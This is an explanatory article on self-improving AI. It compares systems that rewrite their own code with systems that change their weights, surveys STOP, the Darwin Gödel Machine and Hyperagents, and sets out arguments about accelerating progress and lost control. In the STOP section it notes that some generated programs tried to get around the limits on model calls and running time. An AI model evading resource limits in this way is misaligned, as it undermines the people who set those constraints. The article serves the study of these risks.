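# Self-Improving AI and Whether Changes to an AI System's Own Code Are a Separate Safety Issue

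## What self-improvement means, and where code ends and weights begin

Self-improving AI is AI that helps produce a better version of itself. Present-day systems can do this by rewriting the ordinary software that surrounds their language model or by causing changes inside the model. Researchers disagree on whether rewriting the software is milder than changing the model, whether it is a safety problem of its own, and whether anyone can keep the two kinds of change separate.

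### A coding agent and its parts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. How it responds is determined by its weights, which are numbers that the program combines with the input through long chains of multiplication and addition. A large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights through a procedure called gradient descent, which measures how far the model's output is from a target, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Once training stops, the model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same no matter how many times a developer calls it.

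A frozen model cannot open a file or run a program by itself, and it retains nothing from one call to the next, so engineers build software around it. A small coding agent, for example, might consist of a model, a file editor, a test runner and a loop, which is a short program of perhaps two hundred lines of Python. When a user submits a bug report, the loop combines it with standing instructions and a description of the two tools, then sends this text to the model. The model replies with text. If the reply requests a file, the loop opens the file, adds its contents to the text and calls the model again. If the reply contains an edit, the loop applies the edit, runs the tests, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the tests pass or the loop reaches its limit on calls.

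Everything in this agent except the model is its scaffold. Many sources from 2026 say "harness" instead, among them Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, who describes a coding agent as the model plus everything a developer builds around it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the same idea as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at time $t$ and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold, which Ren and colleagues divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Scaffold improvement changes only $\Sigma$, so $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$, while model improvement changes only $\theta$. They exclude from the pair the working text that accumulates during a single task. That text strongly affects what the model produces next, but the agent normally discards it when the task ends, and they count a change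 as self-improvement only if it is meant to outlast the task.

### What the agent could change

A coding agent edits files, and its own scaffold consists of files, so it can edit its scaffold unless its permissions prevent it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because both people and agents can inspect and edit the scaffold from outside the model.

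The table lists what the agent could alter, from the shallowest part to the deepest.

| Part | An example in the coding agent | Does the model stay frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Add "run the whole test suite before finishing" to the standing instructions | Yes |
| Memory | Save a note that one project's tests need a running database | Yes |
| Tools | Write a search tool, so that the model need not open files one by one | Yes |
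| Control program | Ask the model for five candidate fixes and keep the one that passes most tests | Yes |
| Procedure that proposes changes | Rewrite the routine that studies failed jobs and suggests edits to the agent | Yes |
| Training code | Alter the script that would train the next version of the model | Yes, until someone or something runs the script |
| Weights | Train the model on records of successful fixes and load the new weights | No |

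Code-level self-improvement covers changes to everything from the prompt to the procedure that proposes changes. Weight-level self-improvement covers changes to the weights and the training of a successor model. Training code has features of both, since an agent edits it with the same file editor as the rest of the scaffold, but its only purpose is to produce different weights. The distinction therefore depends on whether the scaffold calls a different model afterwards, not on which kind of file was edited.

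Over the past few years, researchers have moved down this list. *Dalek* (2026) describes how they first optimized prompts, then structured context, then workflows and harness code, and most recently the optimizer's own code. Work on weights proceeded separately. *SIA* (2026) describes this split, with an agent rewriting the scaffold around a fixed model in one line of research and a training program updating the model inside a fixed scaffold in the other. It presents a system that does both.

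The order of the table is a convention, and others order the layers differently. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) ranks them as prompt, memory, weights and then scaffold code, which it calls the most fundamental. Presumably this is because a system that can rewrite its own control program can reorganize how it operates, while a fixed procedure for adjusting weights leaves that organization unchanged. The table puts weights last because every call the agent makes passes through them, whatever the scaffold looks like. Neither ordering shows which kind of change is more dangerous.

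Some methods that change the weights also blur the line between code and weights. Chen and colleagues define test-time training as updating the weights during deployment, in response to the current query or session. An agent's model may therefore change during everyday use, without a separate training phase. In most weight-level methods, the model chooses or generates the training data and gradient descent then updates the weights, but *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) presents a system in which the model writes a program that is itself the edit to the weights.

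### Modification, improvement and recursion

An agent can change itself without getting better, and it can get better without getting better at improving. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives each case a name:

- Self-modification is a change by a program to its own code, with no gain in ability. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves this way to escape detection.
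- Self-improvement is a change after which the program performs better.
- Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which the program also, in Yampolskiy's words, "gets better at getting better".

If the coding agent renames the variables in its loop, it has modified itself. If it writes a search tool and then fixes 40 bugs out of 100 where it used to fix 35, it has improved itself. If the new version also finds better edits to its own scaffold than the old version would have, the improvement is recursive.

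Applying a program to itself is not enough for recursion in this sense. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimizes other programs for speed, run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. Buying more memory does not qualify either, because the system runs better but is no better at improving itself. A system that engineers a faster kind of memory would meet his definition. He knew of no working example in 2015, and in July 2026 Zhang and colleagues judged that still no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong, recursive form.

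All of these definitions depend on the word "better", so they require some way to measure improvement. Usually, a program called the improver proposes and selects changes, and a score called the utility function determines whether each change stays. For the coding agent, the score might be the share of bugs fixed on a set of practice problems. Chen and colleagues trace every failure they catalogue to this dependence on a score, and they base their main distinction on it. In bounded self-refinement, a fixed evaluator outside the system judges each change. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also alters the criteria or the machinery by which it improves, with no fixed reference outside it. Nearly all the papers in their survey belong to the bounded kind. This distinction is separate from the one between code and weights, because an agent could rewrite its scoring program while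 its model stays frozen, or retrain its model without changing the score.

Current usage is looser. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that work on software agents now applies "recursive self-improvement" to loops that improve something outside the model while the model stays frozen. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, the system repeatedly rewrites a harness using a record of earlier attempts, but the model, the evaluator and the program that optimizes the harness are all fixed. By Yampolskiy's standard, this looks like repeated rather than recursive self-improvement, since the improver never improves. Earlier work used the phrase more carefully. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), a scaffold improved itself through calls to a frozen model, and the paper said explicitly that this was not full recursive self-improvement because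 the model did not change.

"Self" is as hard to define as "recursive". *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) applies a workable criterion, requiring that the change be made to the system that runs the loop, meaning its weights, harness, memory or improver. A coding agent could spend a week improving a customer's website without meeting this criterion, but it would meet it by editing its own test runner.

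One can also draw the boundary much wider. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a loop of improvement can run through human researchers, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, with no single program rewriting itself. An AI company that uses its model to write much of the code for the next model would be the "self" in such a loop. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require the loop to run without ongoing human supervision and each round to build on the last, so they would exclude that company while its staff keep correcting the work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects to forecasts of rapid takeoff on the grounds that where one draws the boundary around a system affects what one concludes it can do. A claim that "AI is improving itself" can therefore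 refer to anything from an edited prompt to the output of a whole laboratory, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other.

### Good, Minsky and the Gödel machine

The idea is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, sometimes dated 1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument is about designing successors and does not depend on which part of a machine changes.

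Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in September 1966 what a program would need to start such a process. He answered, in a text reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, that the program must understand, at least crudely, how it solves problems and must be able to tell when a change has made it better. The programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin. In a longer passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky called this point a threshold and said it was hard to know how close it was. A modern coding agent meets both conditions to some extent, since it can read its own source code and compare versions by their test scores. Much of the present dispute is about whether that amounts to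 a genuine capacity for self-improvement in Minsky's sense.

Neither man gave a procedure. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, did. A Gödel machine starts with a program that contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its starting code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function. Typically that function is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

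$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's present state, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$ and $T$ the end of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might respond. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and attempted proofs. When it proves that making a rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search for other rewrites, so a successful proof also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worth it. Schmidhuber's theorem that each accepted change is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function, relies on this.

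Such proofs are unattainable in practice for several reasons, two of which Schmidhuber acknowledged. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must miss some real improvements. A machine with limited time and memory can use only the improvements whose proofs it finds within those limits. Yampolskiy adds that searching all possible programs for a provably better one is computationally infeasible.

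Systems that learn pose a further obstacle. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, observe that people judge these systems by noisy measurements, which makes formal proofs of benefit difficult to obtain. The coding agent, for example, could not prove that rewording one line of its prompt would help, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how billions of weights will respond to the new wording, or axioms that describe the bugs users will report next month.

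Working systems therefore use tests where Schmidhuber required a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that edits its own repository around a frozen model, drops the proof requirement as impractical and relies on benchmark results. Wu and colleagues keep part of the old guarantee. Their method accepts a change only when the statistical evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of ever accepting a useless change below a limit the user sets. This guarantee covers only the score being tested, so a change can pass every check and still do harm if the score leaves out something people care about.

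Schmidhuber's machine was a single program that could rewrite any part of itself. A present-day agent has a scaffold that it can rewrite in minutes and a model whose weights stay the same unless someone trains or edits them, so it can improve one without changing the other. This raises two questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on the other. Is it dangerous for AI systems to improve themselves, because progress becomes too fast to manage or because people lose control over the result? If so, does the danger depend on whether the system changes its scaffold or its weights?

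## How a system rewrites its own scaffold

Whether it is dangerous for a system to rewrite its scaffold depends partly on what the rewriting involves. Since 2023, researchers have built several systems that rewrite the scaffold around a frozen model. They differ mainly in which parts of the improvement procedure their builders let them edit.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is the simplest of these systems. Zelikman and colleagues began with a short program that they called the seed improver. It takes a piece of code, a utility function that scores such code, and a language model. It asks the model for several better versions of the code, scores each one and returns the version with the highest score. In symbols,

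$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

where $I$ is the improver, $u$ the utility function, $s$ the code it receives (called the solution), $L$ the language model and $s'$ the code it returns.

The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can receive its own source as the solution. It then needs a utility function that scores improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues called the meta-utility. To compute it, they let an improver work on each task in a set $D$ and average the scores of the solutions it returns:

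$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

An improver therefore scores well if it makes other programs better. Nothing in the formula measures how well it improves improvers. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that the two skills go together, and they acknowledged that an improver can get better at the tasks without getting better at rewriting itself. The update rule puts the pieces together:

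$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Improver $t$ is whatever improver $t-1$ returns when it receives its own code and the meta-utility.

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten bits, each with a label that tells whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions is odd or even. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. The first round of self-improvement went as follows:

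1. The seed improver received its own source code as the solution and the meta-utility as the score.
2. It put both into a prompt and asked GPT-4 for better versions of the code.
3. It tested each candidate by running it. The candidate called GPT-4 to improve a crude parity-solving program, and the meta-utility measured the accuracy of the result on 20 puzzles. It did this five times and took the average.
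4. It returned the candidate with the highest average, which became improver 1.

In the second round, improver 1 did the same to its own code, using whatever search method it had gained in the first. The prompts for rewriting the improver never included the parity puzzle, so GPT-4 could not write parity-solving tricks into the improver.

GPT-4 often proposed standard search methods, such as beam search, which keeps the best few attempts and extends each one; genetic algorithms, which alter and combine earlier attempts; and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse versions early in a search and fewer later. After ten rounds, one improver kept its three best solutions and switched between refining them and trying something new, depending on which had recently worked better. Some proposals resembled scaffolds that researchers published only after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021.

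Average accuracy on unseen puzzles rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies such as randomly replacing text in a program, which did little damage to a short parity solver but broke the longer improver. Mixtral mostly made small, harmless changes, such as better documentation. The same loop could therefore improve or degrade a scaffold, depending on which frozen model did the rewriting.

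Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, produced by four rounds on the parity puzzle, and applied it unchanged to five other tasks. One was 3-SAT, in which a program looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Another was maxcut, in which a program divides a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible.

| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
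|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improved improver did better on every task, which suggests that it had acquired a general search method. But the researchers had picked it for its performance, so the table indicates what STOP could produce rather than what it usually produced.

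STOP could rewrite every line of the improver, but not the model's weights, the tasks, the utility functions, the meta-utility or the number of rounds. It was supposed to stay within limits on model calls and running time, although some of the programs it generated tried to get around them. It kept only one improver at a time, so the result of a bad round became the starting point for the next.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

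The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids that last problem by keeping an archive of every working agent it produces. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the archive starts with a single coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools, one that runs commands and one that can only view or overwrite whole files. Over the course of 80 iterations, the system chooses agents from the archive, has each produce a modified copy of itself, and tests the copies.

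The choice of parent is random but weighted. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of benchmark tasks that agent $i$ has solved and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code, its chance of selection is

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that has solved half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that has solved only a fifth of its tasks but has no children gets 0.047, so the system is about equally likely to choose either one. Any agent without a perfect score can still be selected.

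A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent. It receives the parent's code, the record of a task the parent failed, and the benchmark's hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as an issue, the kind of report programmers file when software needs a fix or a new feature. The parent resolves this issue in its own repository, and the edited repository is the child.

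The child first attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents then attempt another 140. The system discards children that fail to run or can no longer edit code and adds all others to the archive, including those that score below their parents.

The design relies on the researchers' stated assumption that an agent that gets better at SWE-bench should also get better at editing itself. Both tasks involve resolving an issue in a software repository, but in self-modification the repository contains the agent's own code.

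The best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, a leading human-designed open-source agent, scored 51.0% on the same tasks in April 2025. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

The researchers also ran weakened versions of the system to see which parts of the design mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a small subset of the benchmark.

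| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit made all later edits harder. The full system's best SWE-bench agent had ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their own parents. A system that always branched from its best agent would not have built on them.

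The full system raised its best score on SWE-bench by 30 points. When the starting agent made all the edits, so that the editor never improved, the best score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11, which is some evidence of recursion in Yampolskiy's sense. However, the full system also spent more than twice as much, at about $22,000 for a run on SWE-bench compared with about $10,000 for a run with a fixed editor. The researchers report the variation between repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so it is hard to tell how much of the 11-point difference on SWE-bench is due to chance. The three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

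A SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Most of the cost seems to come from testing, since one evaluation on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Evaluating an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini, a cheaper model, cost about $5.

The edits behind these gains look like ordinary software engineering. Agents changed the file tool so it could show selected lines and replace specific text instead of handling whole files. They changed the workflow so that the agent made several attempts at a task and asked a model to choose the best one. One edit added a check for patches that were empty or changed only test files. When the check failed, the agent restored the repository and tried again, up to three attempts in total, with a note in the prompt explaining what had gone wrong. These edits are in the lineage of the best agents, but that alone does not show how much each one contributed.

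Such changes might help only the model they were developed with. To check, the researchers replaced the model in the best SWE-bench agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved scaffold 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. The researchers cite both experiments as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot gains of little more than one point are weak support.

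Transfer between the benchmarks was similarly uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the starting agent's 20.0%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit its agents' prompts, tools and workflow. It could not change the weights of its models, the benchmarks, the rule for choosing parents or the rule for admitting agents to the archive. The diagnosis step was also fixed, since a person had chosen o1 for it and written the instructions. The agents could get better at carrying out improvements, but the procedure for choosing what to improve stayed the same. The researchers envisaged later versions that would rewrite their own training scripts to update the model, but did not attempt this.

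### Hyperagents

The fixed diagnosis limits the Darwin Gödel Machine to coding. An agent that improved at writing poetry would not necessarily improve at editing Python, and instructions for diagnosing a coding agent would be of little use to it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) addresses this by making the procedure that generates improvements editable as well.

A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work that is scored, such as reviewing a paper. The meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. It starts with only an instruction to modify any part of the codebase, the location of earlier test results, and the number of iterations left, so it must work out for itself what went wrong and what to change. Hyperagents keep the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and weighted choice of parents, with small adjustments.

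Suppose the task agent rejects too many good papers. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the fixed diagnosis step would write up the problem as an issue, and the agent would edit its code to resolve it. A hyperagent could make the same edit, and could also give its meta agent a routine for comparing rejection rates across generations, which its descendants would use whenever they decided what to change.

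Ren and colleagues describe an earlier system, Gödel Agent, that modifies itself through monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Gödel Agent with Hyperagents because both make the modification procedure editable.

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on several kinds of work, ran each experiment five times and reported the median. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7% from a higher starting point, so making the improvement procedure editable brought no clear advantage in coding.

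The next experiment combined two tasks outside coding. In one, the agent predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted research papers. In the other, it wrote reward functions, which are programs that score a simulated robot's behaviour while the robot learns. This learning changes the weights of the robot's controller but not those of the hyperagent's model. During self-improvement, the agent wrote reward functions for walking forward. In the final test, it had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

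Over 100 iterations, the paper-review score rose from zero to 71.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 75%. The starting agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required format. A coin toss would get about half of these decisions right, so the improvement in judgement is much smaller than 71 points. An existing human-designed AI reviewer scored 63.0%. On the robot task, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A reward function that rewarded only height scored 0.348 and trained the robot to stand tall, while the hyperagents' reward functions almost always trained it to jump.

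The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both tasks. When the researchers rewrote its diagnosis instructions by hand for the new tasks, it reached 59.0% on paper review and 0.348 on the robot task. The hyperagents scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. This supports the modest claim that a system that edits its own improvement procedure can do about as well as one whose procedure people have adapted to the task.

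To find out whether the meta agents had really become better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues used a measure called improvement@$k$. A meta agent produces up to $k$ new task agents from a starting task agent $A$, and the measure is the gain in test score from $A$ to the best of them:

$$\text{imp@}k = \text{score}(A_{\text{best}}) - \text{score}(A)$$

The meta agent stays fixed throughout, so the measure captures only how well it improves task agents, not any further improvement to itself. The researchers took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics and gave them 50 iterations on the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

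| What carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, tested in the same way, had a median gain of zero. This test gives more direct evidence of recursion than the earlier systems do, because it measures the skill of improving separately from the skill of doing the task.

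The starting agent again scored zero because its output was in the wrong format, so the first useful improvement was to fix the format. A longer experiment also suggests that the advantage of transferred code was mainly speed. When hyperagents had 200 iterations on olympiad grading and could keep editing their meta agents, those that began with transferred code reached 64.0% and those that began from scratch reached 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

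Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer largely to two features the meta agents added to themselves. One was a performance tracker, which recorded every generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising. The other was a memory that stored conclusions as well as numbers. In one note, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 had judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine the two.

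Hyperagents still could not change their model's weights, the tasks, the program that scored them or the number of iterations. They also could not change how parents were chosen, except in a preliminary side experiment. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls systems of this kind "fully open-ended", but Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

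### From the Huxley to the Mendel Gödel Machine

Other successors kept the focus on coding and changed how the search works. Live-SWE-Agent, which Ren and colleagues describe as the first software agent to evolve while it is running, rewrites its scaffold during a job, mainly by making new tools. The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps the archive but chooses parents differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine rates a potential parent by its own score, but a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates it by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

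As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the rule, the system draws a random number for each agent $a$ from a probability distribution:

$$\pi_a^C \sim \text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s^C(a)),\ \kappa(1+n_f^C(a))\big)$$

Here $n_s^C(a)$ and $n_f^C(a)$ are the numbers of task attempts on which the clade has succeeded and failed, and $\kappa$ controls how widely the draws vary. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. If an agent has solved 2 tasks out of 10 and its descendants have solved 60 out of 90, its draw is based on 62 out of 100. Draws vary widely for a clade with few test results, so the system still explores it occasionally.

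The Mendel Gödel Machine, released in August 2026, builds on this search and changes the evidence that an agent sees before it edits itself. In the earlier coding systems, each edit started from the record of a single task, usually a failure. Liu and colleagues added two kinds of comparison, both based on records already in the archive:

- Clonal mutation is their name for the older method, in which the agent studies one of its failures.
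- Reaction-norm mutation gives the agent its records on two different tasks, at least one of which it failed, and asks it to find a pattern that explains both.
- Cross-lineage hybridization gives the agent its own record on a task and the record of an agent from another branch on the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the first tries to work out what it did differently and to build that behaviour into its own code. It does not copy the other agent's files.

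A simple model shows why comparison might help. Suppose a task depends on five features of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An agent that sees only this failure and picks a feature to repair at random has a one-in-five chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails because of the same fault, and the two tasks share only two features, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, provided the comparison does point to the fault. In their simulations, the advantage disappeared when the comparison carried no extra information.

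The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. The Huxley and Mendel systems started from the same agent, and each could run up to 200 task evaluations and create up to 24 new agents.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The SWE-bench subset has 60 tasks, so the five-point difference between the two systems amounts to three tasks and could easily be due to chance. The difference on Polyglot is larger, and the Mendel agent scored 93.3% on the full 225-task benchmark. Removing reaction-norm mutation lowered the Polyglot subset score to 79.7%, and removing hybridization lowered it to 74.6%, slightly below the Huxley system's score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs and that the models may have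 seen some of the public benchmark material in training. Evolving an agent on SWE-bench took about 96 hours on eight H100 processors.

They also tested the scaffolds on harder or less familiar work. The Mendel scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, which uses larger and harder software projects, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley scaffold lowered it to 13.3%. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, the starting agent scored 41.7%, the Huxley scaffold 43.3% and the Mendel scaffold 55.0%.

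The results differed when Liu and colleagues moved the scaffolds that had evolved on SWE-bench to another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The starting scaffold scored 45.0%, the Huxley scaffold 70.0% and the Mendel scaffold 75.0%. Most of the benefit came from using an evolved scaffold, and the choice between the two systems mattered much less.

The Mendel Gödel Machine can rewrite the source code of its coding agents, but not the search program around them. That program chooses the parent, picks one of three kinds of edit and selects the records the agent sees. The agents cannot change these rules, the benchmark tasks, the scoring or the model's weights. People wrote the procedure that selects the evidence for each improvement, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the design is closer to that system than to Hyperagents in this respect.

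## The case that any self-improving AI is dangerous

Two arguments for treating self-improvement as dangerous apply whether a system rewrites its scaffold or trains a new model. Progress could become too fast for people to manage, and people could lose control over what the system becomes. Good's 1966 essay contained both ideas, in its description of an intelligence explosion and its condition that the machine be docile.

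### Why progress might accelerate

The argument about speed is that AI could relieve a shortage of researchers. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought suggests that fewer than a hundred people may be driving the biggest innovations in AI. If an AI system could match them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of it, and each generation of systems could help design the next.

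Whether such a process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\phi}R^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software and $R$ is the amount of research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much adding researchers helps, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\phi$ measures how past progress affects the next step. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

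As long as people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems do it, $R$ grows with $A$, because better software supplies more research labour. Setting $R = A$ gives a proportional growth rate of

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\phi+\lambda-1}$$

This rate rises as $A$ rises if $\phi + \lambda$ is greater than 1. When $\phi$ is below 1, that is the same as saying that

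$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1$$

Roughly, $r$ is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if $r$ is above 1, because each doubling of effort improves the software enough to more than double effort again. If $r$ is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

If $\phi = 0$ and the first doubling takes six months, each later doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before it.

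| | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 1.2$ | 6 months | 5.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 35 months |
| $r = 0.8$ | 6 months | 6.9 | 7.9 | 20.9 | 121 months |

After about a year, the two cases are hard to tell apart because both have produced roughly two doublings. But a thousandfold improvement takes less than three years with $r = 1.2$ and about ten years in the other case. With $r = 1.2$, the equation also implies infinitely many doublings within 46 months, which is impossible for any real process, so $r$ would have to fall at some point.

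Setting $\phi$ to zero simplifies the arithmetic, but $r$ can then exceed 1 only if doubling the researchers more than doubles the output, which is unlikely. A more plausible way to get $r = 1.2$ is $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\phi = 0.5$. The doublings then take 6, 5.6 and 5.2 months, so growth still accelerates, but more gradually.

Estimates of $r$ are too uncertain to settle the matter. In a 2025 Forethought analysis, Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden used a range from about 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint near 1.2, which includes both rapid acceleration and a marked slowdown. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months.

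One objection is that research needs computing power as well as labour. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million artificial researchers with no more chips than before would spend most of their time waiting for results. Supporters of the argument reply that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Better software helps less if researchers have to try an idea at full scale to find out whether it works.

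Another objection is that the problems get harder. If $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -1$, then $r$ is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, for example 6, 12 and then 24 months. Yampolskiy describes an extreme case of this slowdown, a program that optimizes its own code until nothing is left to gain.

The model also assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still had to do a fifth of it at their old pace, the research could never go more than five times as fast, however good the AI became. In 2025 Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, told Transformer that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering by itself. Coding agents have since made that judgement out of date, but the limit he had in mind still applies to any work they cannot do.

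Acceleration would be dangerous mainly because safety work takes time. In the example with $r = 1.2$, the tenth doubling takes 1.7 months. If a safety evaluation took three months, the developer would have improved the system almost fourfold by the time the results came in. Davidson worries that this would happen just as the most extreme risks from AI were emerging, when he thinks it is most important to go slowly.

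### Why people might lose control

The argument about control can hold even if progress is slow. If a developer tests and approves the coding agent from the first section, then lets it edit its scaffold twenty times, nobody has tested the program that now runs. Such changes have been observed in practice. Every agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced differed from the program the researchers started with.

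Showing that the untested version is less safe requires a further argument. Suppose each revision has a 99% chance of leaving some safety property intact, independently of the others. The property then has a 37% chance of surviving 100 revisions. Testing every version would catch many failures, but testing seems to have been the main expense of the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though those tests measured only coding skill.

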